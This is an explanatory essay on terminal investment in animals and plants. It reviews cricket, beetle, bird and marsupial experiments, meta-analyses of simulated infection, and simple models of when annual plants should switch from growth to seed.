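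The experiment also found no harm from the extra calling. After the two nights, the researchers gave the males water but no food and recorded when they died. Males injected with dead bacteria died sooner than the others. If the extra calling had shortened lives, the injection should have shortened old males' lives more than young males', because only the old males called more. The experiment found no such difference, although starvation may have hidden it. As with the sparrows, the evidence for extra effort is stronger than the evidence that the effort harmed the animals later.

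### Why the same infection can push young and old apart

Duffield and colleagues had proposed an explanation for this kind of result in their 2017 review. An animal with a mild infection can recover, so it should spend less on breeding and more on defence. As the infection worsens, defence becomes less likely to work, until the animal does better to abandon it and breed. The terminal investment threshold is the level of threat at which breeding becomes the better response. Anything else that lowers residual reproductive value, such as old age, should lower the threshold too.

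The worked example can reproduce this with one change. The illness in the first version halved survival whatever the animal did. Suppose instead that the animal can fight the infection with its reserves, so that

s = 0.8(1 − e)³

A sick animal that skips breeding has an 80% chance of surviving. If it breeds at half effort, its chance falls to 10%, compared with 40% for a healthy animal at the same effort.

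Take a young animal with V = 2.5. Its expected total is

W = 2√e + 2(1 − e)³

The gain from a little more effort is still 1/√e, but the loss is now 6(1 − e)². Near zero effort the loss is about 6, three times what it is for a healthy animal, so the best restrained effort falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. Near full effort the loss is almost nothing, because the animal has already used up the reserves that might have saved it. Above a certain level of effort, the animal therefore does better by increasing its effort to the maximum.

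The animal therefore has two reasonable options, resting almost completely or going all out. Effort levels in between are worse, with a score of only 1.66 at about 0.52. Resting scores about 2.17 and going all out scores 2.0, so the young animal should rest.

Take an old animal with V = 1.5. When it is healthy, its best effort is about 0.69. When it is infected, holding back scores at most about 1.51, at an effort of about 0.14, while going all out still scores 2.0, so its best effort rises to 1. The same infection makes the young animal nearly stop breeding.

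A more serious infection also changes the better choice for the young animal. If its chance of surviving is only 70% even with full rest, resting scores about 1.95, slightly less than the 2.0 from full effort.

| Infection | Chance of survival | Best effort, young (V = 2.5) | Best effort, old (V = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8(1 − e) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Mild | 0.8(1 − e)³ | 0.03 | 1 |
| Severe | 0.7(1 − e)³ | 1 | 1 |

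With the mild infection, the switch comes at a V of about 2.26. An animal just above that value should almost stop breeding, and one just below it should put everything into breeding, though the two have nearly the same prospects. Near the switch point the two options score almost equally well, so selection would do little to remove animals that chose the worse one. Duffield and colleagues describe a mathematical model by other researchers in which selection usually favours either defence or terminal investment, but both can persist in one population when the infection is mild and breeding harms the host. A group's average could therefore change gradually with dose, or hardly at all, while individuals were responding in opposite ways.

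### Where the crickets fit the model and where they don't

The same doses increased calling in old males and, at least at the highest dose, reduced it in young ones. The crickets therefore fit the main prediction, but they fit the other predictions less well.

In the worked example, a healthy old animal works much harder than a healthy young one, but the untreated old crickets called far less than the untreated young ones. Tired muscles can't fully explain this, because old males given the two higher doses called for longer than untreated young males. Duffield and colleagues suggest that old males normally hold back and stop doing so when their prospects get worse, the same explanation suggested for the old boobies. An infection that is likely to kill the animal anyway would remove the reason to spare a worn body. Nobody has tested this in crickets. The equipment also couldn't record the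 quality of the song while timing it, so the old males could have been calling for longer but more weakly.

The young males' effort also never went back up, even at the highest dose. Duffield and colleagues suggest that either young males never make a terminal investment or the highest dose was still below their threshold. The second explanation is hard to disprove, because a researcher can always say that the dose should have been higher.

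In one experiment, female burying beetles injected with dead bacteria raised heavier broods whatever their age. Duffield and colleagues point out that the single dose may have been above the threshold for every age group, in which case the result would not count against a threshold that depends on age. They may be right, but a model that can explain both a difference between ages and the lack of one needs a stricter test. That test would use enough doses to show whether effort falls and then rises at both ages, and whether the rise starts at a lower dose in old animals.

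Pea aphids come closest to showing the whole curve of reproduction against dose, though at only one age. Low doses of a live bacterium reduced their reproduction below that of uninfected aphids, and higher doses raised it to the highest level in the experiment. At the highest dose, reproduction collapsed, probably because the bacterium was killing the aphids. Because the bacterium was alive, it, rather than the aphids' own response to infection, might have caused the rise.

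### Later experiments with insects

Foo and colleagues found some support for the threshold model when they pooled experiments on many species, but individual follow-up experiments have had mixed results. One of the more encouraging is a 2019 experiment on decorated crickets, *Inbreeding alters context-dependent reproductive effort and immunity in male crickets*. After a low dose of the infection cue, outbred males called less than untreated ones and inbred males called more. Inbreeding usually harms health, so inbred males probably have fewer future chances to reproduce, and the model predicts that they should start calling more at a lower dose. But the inbred males also had stronger antibacterial activity and more immune cells than the outbred ones, so it isn't clear that they were less healthy.

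Diet had no such effect. In *Macronutrient intake and simulated infection threat independently affect life history traits*, Duffield, Hampton and colleagues (2020) fed male decorated crickets for three weeks on food rich in either carbohydrate or protein. Earlier work had shown that the carbohydrate-rich diet maximises calling and the protein-rich diet maximises one kind of immune response. They then gave these males, which were about as old as the old group had been, the same five treatments as in 2018. They expected the carbohydrate-fed males to switch at a lower dose.

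Carbohydrate-fed males called more, but diet made no clear difference to how the 391 surviving males responded to the injections. In 2018, the old males' clearest increases in calling came after the middle and highest doses. In 2020, only the low dose had a clear effect. Fewer males called after it, but those that did called for longer. This is weak evidence of terminal investment, because the low dose may have silenced the males that would have called least, which would raise the average among the remaining callers even if no male called for longer than before.

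Deaths at the highest dose make the 2020 result harder to interpret. Males given that dose were at least twice as likely to die during the two nights of recording as males in the other groups. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the males that died may have been the ones putting the most into calling, leaving the more cautious ones to be counted. If so, the experiment would have missed terminal investment at the dose where the model predicts it. A heavy enough dose of dead bacteria is a real threat to the animal, which makes the model hard to test in general, because tests need threats near the point where defence fails.

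Duffield and colleagues also describe an experiment on fruit flies in which infected females laid extra eggs only if they had eaten plenty of protein. But if poor food lowers an animal's prospects, the poorly fed females should have been the first to lay more eggs. Perhaps they tried to but lacked the protein.

Rutkowski, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, tested the model in the Pacific field cricket. They assigned 90 males to treatment 10 days after becoming adults and 108 at 20 days, about three-quarters of the average adult lifespan in their laboratory. The males received salt solution or one of three doses of lipopolysaccharide. The researchers measured calling time and many other traits, including the structure of the courtship song, mating, eggs, hatching and the weight of the spermatophore, the packet of sperm and fluid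 that a male passes to the female.

Older males made spermatophores (sperm packets) about a tenth heavier than those of younger males, whatever dose they had received. Rutkowski and colleagues interpret this as terminal investment triggered by age. But partners of the older males laid no more eggs, and no larger share of their eggs hatched. A heavier spermatophore could still help a male whose partner mates with several others, as females of this species usually do, but the experiment couldn't test this because each female had only one male during the egg count. Older males also left longer gaps between bouts of calling, so they may have been shifting effort from courtship to sperm, or just tiring. The older group lived longer after the injection than the younger group, which is odd if they had less time left to live. One possible reason is that about 15% of the older males had died before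 the injection, compared with 4% of the younger males, so the weaker ones may already have died.

The effect of dose depended on age in only two of the many measures. Young males given the lowest dose made fewer calls in their first bout than young controls. Old males had more bouts of calling than old controls after the lowest and highest doses, but not after the middle one. Both results are in the direction the model predicts, but a real threshold should not disappear at the middle dose, and some patterns will appear by chance among so many measures. The groups were also small, with 7 to 12 males each in the count of first-bout calls, and Rutkowski and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. Deaths were a problem here as well, since 16 of the 50 males given the highest dose died before the mating test, compared with none of the 47 controls.

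Rutkowski and colleagues count a response as terminal investment only if it exceeds the control animals' level. That rule would exclude cases where low doses reduce breeding and high doses only bring it back to normal. They also describe an experiment on another species, the southern ground cricket, that looks more like the 2018 result. At higher doses, older males put more effort into their calls and younger males put in less. However, the males' mating success did not change.

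*Dynamic terminal investment in male burying beetles* (Farchmin, Eggert and colleagues, 2020) did measure the young produced. Burying beetles bury a small dead animal, and both parents raise their larvae on it. Males injected with heat-killed bacteria before their first breeding attempt showed no terminal investment. After another injection at a later attempt, the same males produced more young than control males did. They also gained less weight while on the carcass, apparently because they ate less of it and left more for the larvae. This is closer to showing a sacrifice than anything in the cricket experiments, since the male gives up food he could have used to maintain himself and breed again. But by the second test the males were older, had bred before and had already had one injection, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also used only one level of threat, so it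 can't show where the threshold was or whether it moved.

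## What 96 papers on simulated infection show together

Experiments on single species have given conflicting results. Vaccinated sparrows laid again, injected brown boobies neglected their chicks, and crickets called more or less depending on their age. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many such experiments, so it can show whether animals breed more on average when something harmless triggers their immune systems.

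Foo and colleagues predicted that they would. They tested this in a registered report, a study whose questions and methods a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect the data. That makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. They listed a few departures from the plan. The most important was a separate analysis of birds and insects, which they added after reviewers commented on the finished paper.

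### Which experiments they pooled

Foo and colleagues searched the literature in January 2020 and again in July 2022, including theses and other unpublished work. They included only experiments that compared adult animals given a non-living immune challenge with adults given a control treatment. They left out humans, laboratory strains and domesticated species, because medicine or artificial breeding may have changed their responses. They also left out groups given a second treatment, such as a special diet.

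The 96 papers covered 54 species, from crustaceans to mammals. They supplied 446 to 572 separate results, depending on the statistical measure, from more than 11,000 animals.

The main measure was the log response ratio, the natural logarithm of the treated group's average divided by the control group's average. If injected birds lay 4.4 eggs on average and control birds lay 4.0, the ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is about 0.095. Zero means no difference, a doubling gives 0.69, and a halving gives −0.69. Small values are close to the percentage change, but larger ones need converting. For example, 0.167 is a rise of about 18%.

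### No average rise

The average was slightly below zero. The table shows this average and some of the subgroups, with 95% intervals (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) as percentages.

| Results pooled | Log response ratio | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.046 | −4% | −9% to +1% |
| Reproductive output (eggs, offspring, hatching) | −0.097 | −9% | −15% to −3% |
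| Size and success of offspring | −0.015 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Behaviour (mating, feeding, incubating) | +0.019 | +2% | −8% to +13% |
| Young animals | −0.066 | −6% | −13% to +1% |
| Old animals | +0.167 | +18% | −7% to +50% |

These data are hard to reconcile with an average rise of more than about 1%. Needle wounds in the control animals do not seem to have hidden a rise, because the average was almost the same whether the control procedure could have triggered an immune response (−0.045) or not (−0.049).

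Reproductive output fell by 9%, which is the clearest result in the table and clearly different from the result for behaviour. *Effects of immune challenge on expression of life-history and immune trait expression* (Nystrand and Dowling, 2020) cites measurements in which an activated immune system raised the resting energy use of mammals by 8% to 57%. In the worked example of a healthy animal, an immune response that made each unit of effort yield 5% fewer young would lower the number of young by about 10%, partly because the animal would then do best to try slightly less hard. The 9% fall therefore suggests a modest drain on energy more than a decision to save strength for later.

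### Why the average hides so much

An average near zero could mean that simulated infection has little effect, or that it pushes different animals in opposite directions. About 97% of the variation between results reflected differences between the experiments or in what they measured, rather than chance in the choice of animals.

Just over half of the variation was between papers, about a third was between results within the same study, and less than 1% was between species. This seems to count against the idea that some species make terminal investments and others don't. But with fewer than two papers per species on average, it is hard to separate the effect of a species from the effect of the laboratory that studied it.

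Duffield and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest an animal's company and the kind of threat it faces may also affect its response. Captive zebra finches injected with lipopolysaccharide became lethargic when alone but stayed as active as control birds in a group with potential mates, although their bodies reacted to the injection in much the same way in both settings. Female house crickets laid more eggs after receiving live bacteria or lipopolysaccharide from the same bacteria, but did not change their laying after exposure to a parasitic fly or to beads that mimicked it.

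Foo and colleagues found no clear difference between challenges derived from germs and inert foreign bodies such as nylon. They did not test the effect of dose. Under the threshold model, weak threats reduce breeding and strong ones increase it, so the average over many doses could be close to zero even if the model were right. An increase limited to old animals could also have little effect on the average, since only 33 of the 506 results in the age comparison came from them. The lack of an average increase is strong evidence against the simple claim that a sign of infection makes animals breed harder, but weak evidence against the threshold model.

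### Old animals

The pooled results on age lean the way the threshold model predicts. Old animals responded more positively than young ones, by 0.22 on the log scale, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.40. But the interval for old animals alone includes no change, so it remains uncertain whether they bred harder than old animals that had not received a simulated infection.

The 98% rise in the old blue-footed boobies' breeding success equals a log response ratio of 0.68, about four times the average for old animals. Most of the results for old animals seem to come from insects, and Foo and colleagues had too few old birds to test the effect of age in birds separately. Among insects alone, old animals again responded more positively than young ones, by 0.18 (interval 0.01 to 0.34).

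The age difference became unclear when Foo and colleagues used another measure, Hedges' *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the scatter within the groups. Suppose control females lay 10 eggs on average and injected females lay 9. The log response ratio, which depends only on the ratio of the averages, is about −0.11 however much individuals vary, while Hedges' *d* is −0.5 if the typical scatter is 2 eggs and −0.25 if it is 4. Foo and colleagues could also include more results with Hedges' *d*, because they could calculate it from papers that reported only a statistical test. The old animals still responded more positively, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A strong effect of age should have appeared with both measures.

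Age also explained only about 4% of the variation between results. Foo and colleagues examined ten possible influences, and only age and the type of trait made a clear difference to the average response. Lifespan did not, although the theory suggests that short-lived species should respond more strongly because they have less future to protect. The species in the dataset had average lifespans ranging from 14 days to more than 13,000 days.

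### A wider spread between individuals

Foo and colleagues also tested a prediction that nobody had examined before. If each animal has its own threshold, the same injection should make some animals cut their effort and others raise it. Effort should then vary more in the injected group than in the control group, even if the average stays the same.

The coefficient of variation, the scatter within a group divided by its average, was about 11% higher in the challenged groups, with an interval from about 0.5% to 23%. The increase was larger in long-lived species.

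This is weaker support than it looks, because the coefficient of variation rises whenever the average falls and the scatter stays the same. The small fall in average breeding would account for a little under half of the increase. When Foo and colleagues analysed the scatter itself, allowing for the average, they no longer found a clear increase, though the estimate was in the same direction. The wider spread could also have other causes. An immune response may exhaust some animals more than others, and earlier meta-analyses found that poor diets and heat also make animals more varied.

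The evidence on age and on variation also comes largely from different animals. Variation among birds rose by about 12% after a challenge, but variation among insects did not change (difference 0.01, interval −0.04 to 0.06). The threshold model would have stronger support if the same species showed both patterns.

### Why the 2017 review was more favourable

Duffield and colleagues concluded in 2017 that terminal investment had "widespread support", while acknowledging many conflicting results. One table in their review classifies 51 entries on outside threats, such as infection, injury and food shortage. It lists 23 as support, 11 as mixed and 11 as no support. In the other 6, the result depended on a second factor such as age.

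Foo and colleagues call this approach vote counting. Only some of the counted experiments simulated infection in animals, and of those, 12 count as support for terminal investment and 7 as no support. Four of the 12 were on yellow mealworm beetles, whose males became more attractive to females after a harmless implant or injection.

Vote counting ignores the size of each effect and treats a fall in breeding the same as no change. The "no" verdicts in the review include one experiment in which vaccinated pied flycatchers bred less successfully and another in which injected lizards produced less. Suppose three experiments find a rise of 5% and a fourth finds a fall of 25%. The vote is three to one in favour of terminal investment, but the average is a fall of 2.5%. A vote can also depend on which trait the reviewer treats as decisive, and Duffield and colleagues note that effort often rises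 in some traits but not in others.

Still, chance alone would rarely produce 12 positive conclusions, because only about one test in 40 would show a statistically significant rise if these injections had no effect. Either some of the animals increased their effort, or researchers measured many traits and emphasised those that rose, or experiments without a rise were less likely to be published.

### Missing results and observers who knew too much

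Foo and colleagues looked for signs that researchers or journals had held back unwelcome results. Results vary more in small experiments than in large ones, so publishing only the striking results would make the small published experiments lean in one direction, but they did not. The results also did not depend clearly on the year of publication, the prestige of the journal or whether a paper reported its statistics in full.

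These checks work best when all researchers prefer the same answer. In this field, some expect an immune response to reduce breeding and others expect it to increase breeding. If both groups published selectively, the missing results could partly cancel out and leave no skew to detect. The checks also can't show whether researchers chose among many traits before writing a paper.

Knowing which animals received the injection can also affect what observers record, especially when they are judging behaviour. Bird experiments with blinded observers, who did not know which birds had been injected, gave results 0.17 lower on the log scale (interval −0.27 to −0.07). This difference of about 16% is several times the size of the average effect. If unblinded observers tended to see the extra effort they were hoping for, the true average for birds may be lower than the published one. In the brown booby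 experiment, published after Foo and colleagues had finished their searches, blinded observers saw less parental care.

The difference may have another cause, because blinded experiments could also differ in species, traits or how carefully they were run. Across all animals, the blinded studies gave slightly higher results, with a very wide margin of error. The bird result also comes from an analysis that Foo and colleagues added at the end. Observer bias is less likely to explain the wider spread among birds, since blinded studies found a larger increase in spread than the others.

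### Live germs do more harm

Nystrand and Dowling studied a related question, how much an immune response harms the rest of an animal's life. Their meta-analysis pooled 53 studies of 37 species, most of them invertebrates, and included live bacteria as well as dead ones. It had 80 results on reproduction, from 29 studies.

Across the 96 papers, an immune challenge reduced reproduction, with an average effect of −0.132 on a scale close to Hedges' *d*. The printed interval of −2.273 to −0.010 must be a misprint, because the standard error of 0.072 implies an interval from about −0.27 to +0.01. The overall reduction is therefore of borderline statistical significance.

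Live germs clearly reduced both survival and reproduction, while dead ones had no clear effect on either. For reproduction, however, the difference between live and dead germs was too small to be certain. The two meta-analyses therefore agree fairly well. A dead germ or a vaccine reduces breeding slightly if at all, and much of the harm reported in the wider literature comes from real infection.

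Reproduction fell more in females than in males. This may help explain why Foo and colleagues found a fall in reproductive output but not in behaviour, since egg counts come from females and many courtship measures come from males.

*Subtle stressors*, a 2025 meta-analysis of blood parasites in songbirds, also found harm from live infection. Infected birds had lower reproductive success (−0.25, interval −0.42 to −0.08) and survival (−0.40). The meta-analysis doesn't cover simulated infection, and no later analysis seems to have replaced the one by Foo and colleagues.

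Newer experiments are testing the combinations of threats that the pooled analysis had to leave out. In *Current reproductive effort shapes the response to infection in a passerine bird*, Andreasson, Hegemann and colleagues gave some female songbirds extra chicks and challenged their immune systems with a bacterial toxin. Females that faced both burdens increased their investment, and their chicks' wings grew about as long as those of chicks in normal-sized broods. Wing length predicts survival after a chick leaves the nest. Foo and colleagues' rules would exclude the females with enlarged broods because they had undergone a second manipulation. Those rules make the average easier to interpret, but we can learn little from it about animals under several pressures at once, which the threshold model predicts will respond most strongly.

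## Antechinuses and annual plants, whose end comes on schedule

The animals described so far responded, or failed to respond, to a sign that their prospects had worsened. Other species need no such sign, because nearly all their members breed once and die at about the same age, a pattern biologists call semelparity. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) estimate in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* that about 5,000 of the million or so named animal species are semelparous.

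In a semelparous species, individuals don't need to raise their effort as their future shrinks, because selection has already set that effort close to the maximum. Selection can favor such effort either because adults were unlikely to survive to another season anyway, or because it produces enough extra offspring to outweigh the parent's death. Only the first case is terminal investment, because there the poor prospects come before the extra effort.

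### Female antechinuses that breed twice

The brown antechinus is an insect-eating Australian marsupial that weighs 20 to 40 grams. It has one mating season a year, lasting about three weeks, and each female raises a single litter each year. A typical litter can weigh about 100 grams at weaning, five times as much as the mother. In most populations only 10% to 15% of females are breeding for the second time, and there is almost no chance of a third season. A mother therefore has little future breeding to protect in her first year and almost none in her second.

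Fisher and Blomberg trapped female antechinuses in south-eastern Australia in 2003 and 2004, mated them in captivity and later released them with their young. They compared the litters of 52 mothers that bred only once with 20 first litters of mothers that survived to breed again, and with 12 second litters. The number of teats limits litter size, so a mother can't invest much more by having more young. Fisher and Blomberg therefore measured how fast the young grew, how many survived to weaning and how much weight the mother lost while producing milk.

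The three kinds of litter grew similarly until about day 65. In the last three weeks or so before weaning, the first litters of mothers that would breed again fell behind, and most of those young died, while most of the young in second litters survived. During the last month of nursing, mothers with second litters lost more than seven times as much weight per day as mothers with first or only litters. All the mothers with second litters disappeared within three months of weaning. Females of this species stay close to where they were born, so the missing mothers had almost certainly died.

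This comes closer than the insect and bird experiments to showing both extra effort and harm to the parent. Practice at raising young could explain better-fed young but not the mothers' weight loss. The older mothers didn't have more weight to lose either, because by mid-lactation they weighed the same as the younger ones.

The evidence that holding back in the first year helps a mother to survive is weaker. The first litters of mothers that bred twice grew more slowly (P = 0.24) and survived less well (P = 0.13) than the litters of mothers that bred only once, but chance could explain both differences. The deaths of young may also help a mother survive, rather than result from her holding back, because she stops producing milk when her young die. The printed growth statistics also seem to compare the litters of mothers that bred only once with second litters, although the text describes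 a comparison with first litters. The results for weight loss and the survival of second litters are firmer, though the weight comparison includes only 26 females in total.

Second-year mothers might also have died however little they put into their young. One female is evidence against this. She had no young in her second season, grew from 29 to 41 grams, and raised a litter in her third. She lost 10 grams in the last month of nursing and disappeared at about the time her young were weaned. But she was only one animal, and she had spent part of two seasons in captivity with regular food and no predators.

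Andrew Cockburn, who studied a closely related species in the wild, concluded that mothers with second litters were wearing out, because their daughters left few surviving young. Fisher and Blomberg suggest that captivity may explain the disagreement. If a few safe, well-fed months signaled that a second season was likely, good mothers might have held back in their first year and put more effort into their second. Nobody has tested this, but if so, even a species with a nearly fixed lifespan adjusts its effort to cues.

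Mothers that bred twice raised an average of 4.2 young to independence, compared with 3.4 for those that bred once. The margin of error is wide enough that breeding twice may have given a real advantage or none. Fisher and Blomberg expect that, without the benefits of captivity, selection would usually favour mothers putting all their effort into the first litter.

### Males that die whether or not they mate

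All male antechinuses die at about eleven and a half months, at the end of their only mating season. Testosterone rises at maturity and sets off their decline. The feedback that normally limits the release of stress hormones then fails, according to *A review of factors influencing the stress response in Australian marsupials*, and the males develop infections and bleeding gut ulcers. Before they fall ill, they barely eat or sleep while searching for mates, and may copulate for 12 to 14 hours at a time. They stop making sperm a month before the season begins and rely on stored sperm.

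Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that males die however often they mate, and even if they never do, and that only castrated males can survive. So the exertion of mating cannot be the whole cause. *Senemorphism* cites experiments in which semelparous mammals kept from reproducing lived several times longer. These findings may be compatible if hormones matter more than mating itself. *Reproductive Suicide* describes similar hormonal control in many other semelparous species, where removing the responsible organ can prevent death.

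Poor prospects probably don't explain the males' strategy, because females share their nests and home ranges and can live for two years. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez favour competition between the sperm of rival males as the explanation. Across 52 species of insect-eating marsupials, male survival after mating was lower in species with larger testes and longer copulation. If the last bit of effort wins a disproportionate share of the young, males do best by holding nothing back, as Pacific salmon do. Male antechinuses have no future largely because of their extreme effort, so they are a poor example of terminal investment.

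### An annual plant with a known last day

An annual plant shows the effect of a known end more clearly, because the end of the season kills it whatever it does. It can use the material it makes to produce seed, which adds to its offspring right away, or to grow leaves, stems and roots, which help it make more material later.

Suppose that each unit of tissue makes r units of new material a day, and that τ days of the season remain. If the plant makes only seed from now on, one more unit of tissue will yield rτ units of seed by the end. Using the same material for seed now yields 1 unit. The plant should therefore keep growing while rτ is greater than 1 and switch entirely to seed when

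rτ = 1, or τ = 1/r

With r = 0.1 a day, the switch comes 10 days before the end of the season, whatever the plant's starting size. That is day 90 of a 100-day season and day 190 of a 200-day season.

If a seedling starts with 1 milligram of tissue and switches from growth to seed on day t, it ends a 100-day season with e^(0.1t) × 0.1(100 − t) milligrams of seed. That is about 6.0 grams for a switch on day 80, 8.1 grams for day 90 and 6.7 grams for day 95. The best schedule is to grow until day 90 and make only seed for the last 10 days.

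Real plants produce seed earlier than this, partly because large plants shade their own leaves. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which doubling a plant's tissue raises its production by only about 74%. The same rule applies, but r is now what one *extra* unit of tissue produces, which falls as the plant grows. With the paper's growth curve and a starting weight of 2.5 milligrams, the switch happens around day 68 of a 100-day season.

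An annual plant dies at the end of the season anyway, so breeding early means losing later growth, not future survival. Otherwise the reasoning is the same as for animals, and reproductive effort rises as there is less future to lose. Mathematicians say a decision problem has a finite horizon when it ends after a known number of steps, and an AI agent trained with a time limit faces such a problem too.

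### When the season may end early

Frost, drought or a grazing animal can kill a plant on an unpredictable day. Koshkin and colleagues model this with a safe period followed by a window in which death is equally likely to come at any moment. Suppose the window runs from day 60 to day 140 and r is still 0.1.

If selection favours the highest average seed output, the plant should wait surprisingly long before switching from growth to seed. Once it is inside the window, with τ days left until the latest possible end, it will live another τ/2 days on average. An extra unit of tissue would then yield an average of rτ/2 units of seed, so the plant should switch when τ = 2/r, which is day 120. Three plants in four die before that day and leave nothing, but the survivors leave enough seed to keep the average across all plants at about 41 grams.

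That is a good strategy only if the plants die independently, for example because animals graze here and there. If one drought kills every plant at once, a single year without seed ends the family line, unless older seeds are still dormant in the soil. Because numbers multiply from year to year, selection then favours the schedule with the highest long-run growth, which is the one that maximises the average *logarithm* of seed output. David King and Jonathan Roughgarden solved this version in 1982, and *Solving Singular Control Problems in Mathematical Biology, Using PASA* (Atkins, Aghaee and colleagues, 2020) works through the solution.

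The plant then grows, later makes both tissue and seed, and finally makes only seed. During the mixed stage, the share of new material that goes into seed equals the ratio of seed to growing tissue the plant has built up so far. In the example, the plant starts making seed at about day 60. The share soon settles at around 14%, rises to 56% by day 112, and then jumps to 100%. Koshkin and colleagues show that, however cautious the schedule, seed production should never start more than 1/r before the earliest possible end of the season, which in the example means not before day 50. Until then, an extra unit of tissue would yield at least as much seed as the material used to build it, even in the shortest season.

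The table shows how much seed a plant starting from 1 milligram would leave, compared with one that somehow responded in advance to the true end. The largest numbers are unrealistic because this model plant never shades itself.

| Season ends | Switch on day 120 | Gradual schedule | Switch 10 days before the true end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 70 | 0 | 0.14 g | 0.40 g |
| Day 100 | 0 | 2.8 g | 8.1 g |
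| Day 140 | 330 g | 55 g | 440 g |

The gradual schedule averages about 12 grams, less than a third of the average for the late switch, but it never leaves the plant without seed. Most real cases lie between these extremes, because some causes of death affect every plant and others affect individuals. In the model, the more closely plants' deaths coincide, the earlier the plants should begin to make seed.

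### A fixed programme or a response to cues

In the table, a plant that could sense the end of a 100-day season would leave about three times as much seed as one on the gradual schedule. If every season lasted exactly 100 days, sensing the end would give no advantage, because a plant that always switched on day 90 would do just as well.

It could even do harm. Suppose that seasons nearly always last 100 days, and that a cue on day 50 indicates an end on day 60. A plant that switches to making seed at once makes 0.15 grams if the cue is right, instead of nothing. If the cue is false, it makes 0.74 grams instead of 8.1. If those are the only two choices, switching yields more seed on average only if the cue is right more than 98% of the time. If a short season kills every plant, a much less reliable cue would justify making some seed, because leaving none would be disastrous.

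Duffield and colleagues argue that shared threats favour fixed strategies and varying threats favour flexible ones. But a flexible response also needs a cue that predicts the individual's own death well enough that the benefit of responding outweighs the harm from false alarms. Where the time of death varies but no cue predicts it, selection should favour a fixed schedule that hedges, like the gradual one.

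Some cases Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez collect fit this well. One species of burrowing wolf spider breeds only once, and wasps kill more than 99% of its mothers when the mothers open their burrows to release their young. Earwigs evolved to breed only once on three occasions, as lineages moved into colder regions, and in some species part of the ovary withers after the first clutch. By contrast, a Brazilian savanna pseudoscorpion, a small relative of spiders, lets its young eat it when food runs short in unpredictable droughts. Female desert wood rats in Death Valley breed once in very hot years but can breed again after cooler ones. The wood rats may not be responding to a cue, because the large body that allows the most young is also lethal in extreme heat.

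For most semelparous species, the explanation is still only a hypothesis. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez found that researchers had proposed a high risk of death after breeding for 96% of the species with any explanation. But about 930 of those are octopuses, squid and their relatives, all covered by a single untested hypothesis. Researchers had proposed a high risk of death after breeding for 47 of the other 87 species.

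*Thermal physiology and activity in relation to reproductive status and sex* reports that day length sets the date of breeding in antechinuses and some related marsupials. Day length is the same for every animal in a place and reliably indicates the date. It is useful only as long as the date predicts the food supply, since nursing mothers need plenty of insects in spring. If a changing climate shifted the insect peak, every female could breed at the wrong time in the same year, with no adult males left alive to father another litter.

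## Old animals that hold back

An antechinus mother in her second year has almost no chance of breeding again, while an old red deer hind may have one more calf or several. By Williams's reasoning, the hind should put more into each calf as her prospects shrink, but biologists usually don't see this. Barreaux, Higginson and colleagues (2022) note in *Incorporating effects of age on energy dynamics predicts nonlinear maternal allocation patterns* that mothers often put more into their offspring as they age and then less, in mammals, birds and invertebrates. The decline could mean that old mothers can't do more, that they are holding back, or that they are trying harder than ever with failing bodies.

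Williams's reasoning also assumes that an animal can expect fewer future offspring as it ages. This is true of deer but not of every animal. The bluehead wrasse, a reef fish, can start life as a female and become male once it is large. A new male may breed so much faster that his expected future offspring increase more than his present ones. In that case, the theory predicts that the fish should put less effort into breeding as it grows, according to *Condition Dependent Effects on Sex Allocation and Reproductive Effort in Sequential Hermaphrodites*.

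### What records of age can hide

When Clutton-Brock named terminal investment in 1984, much of the evidence that effort rises with age came from large hoofed mammals such as the red deer he studied. A red deer hind usually has one calf a year, so extra effort can't show up as a larger litter. Researchers have to look for it in her milk, her calf's growth and survival, or her own condition. All of these can change with age for reasons unrelated to her effort.

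Average breeding success can rise with age simply because poor breeders die early. Suppose that half of 100 young hinds raise a calf in 80% of years and the other half in 40%, for an average of 60%. If 40 of the good mothers and 10 of the poor ones reach old age, the average among old hinds is 72%, although no hind has changed. The bias can also run the other way if the hardest-working mothers die first, because the old hinds will then be the ones that never worked very hard. Torres, Drummond and Velando (2011), in *Parental Age and Lifespan Influence Offspring Recruitment*, call this selective disappearance.

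Practice, social rank and physical decline also distort the records of old hinds. Hoffman, Higham and colleagues (2010) point out in *Terminal investment and senescence in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) on Cayo Santiago* that decline and rising effort can even happen together.

Terminal investment should be easiest to see in an animal's last season, but by then the animal may already be sick, and its final brood may do badly however hard it tries. Researchers can deal with some of these problems by following the same individuals for life and comparing each animal with itself. They still have to separate the effect of being old from the effect of being close to death.

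### Chamois that skip poor years

Morin, Rughetti and colleagues (2016) followed 97 marked female Alpine chamois, a goat-like mammal, from 2007 to 2013. They weighed the females between April and August and recorded which ones had a kid with them. Breeding success peaked at 70% among females aged four to seven and began to decline at eight, earlier than in other studies of hoofed mammals.

Old females were less likely than younger ones to breed in poor years, even though they were heavier. Terminal investment predicts the opposite. A young female that skips a bad year will probably see a good one, but an old female may not, so she has less reason to wait. The old females' greater weight also makes it harder to argue that they were too weak to breed.

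Breeding in a bad year can endanger the parent as well as the young. *Interaction Between Age and Individual Heterogeneity Shapes Breeding Probability in a Long‐Lived Marine Ectotherm* explains that a long-lived animal can therefore leave more descendants by skipping such years. Morin and colleagues think that the chamois become more conservative in this way as they age.

The evidence that old female chamois hold back is incomplete, because the study found no clear sign that breeding harmed females of any age, and nursing a kid had no effect on a mother's weight. The researchers attribute this to a cautious strategy, in which females breed only when they are in good enough condition. But breeding may do chamois little harm, in which case an old female would gain nothing by skipping a year. The old females also varied a great deal in their breeding success, so some may have been worn out while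 others were as capable as ever.

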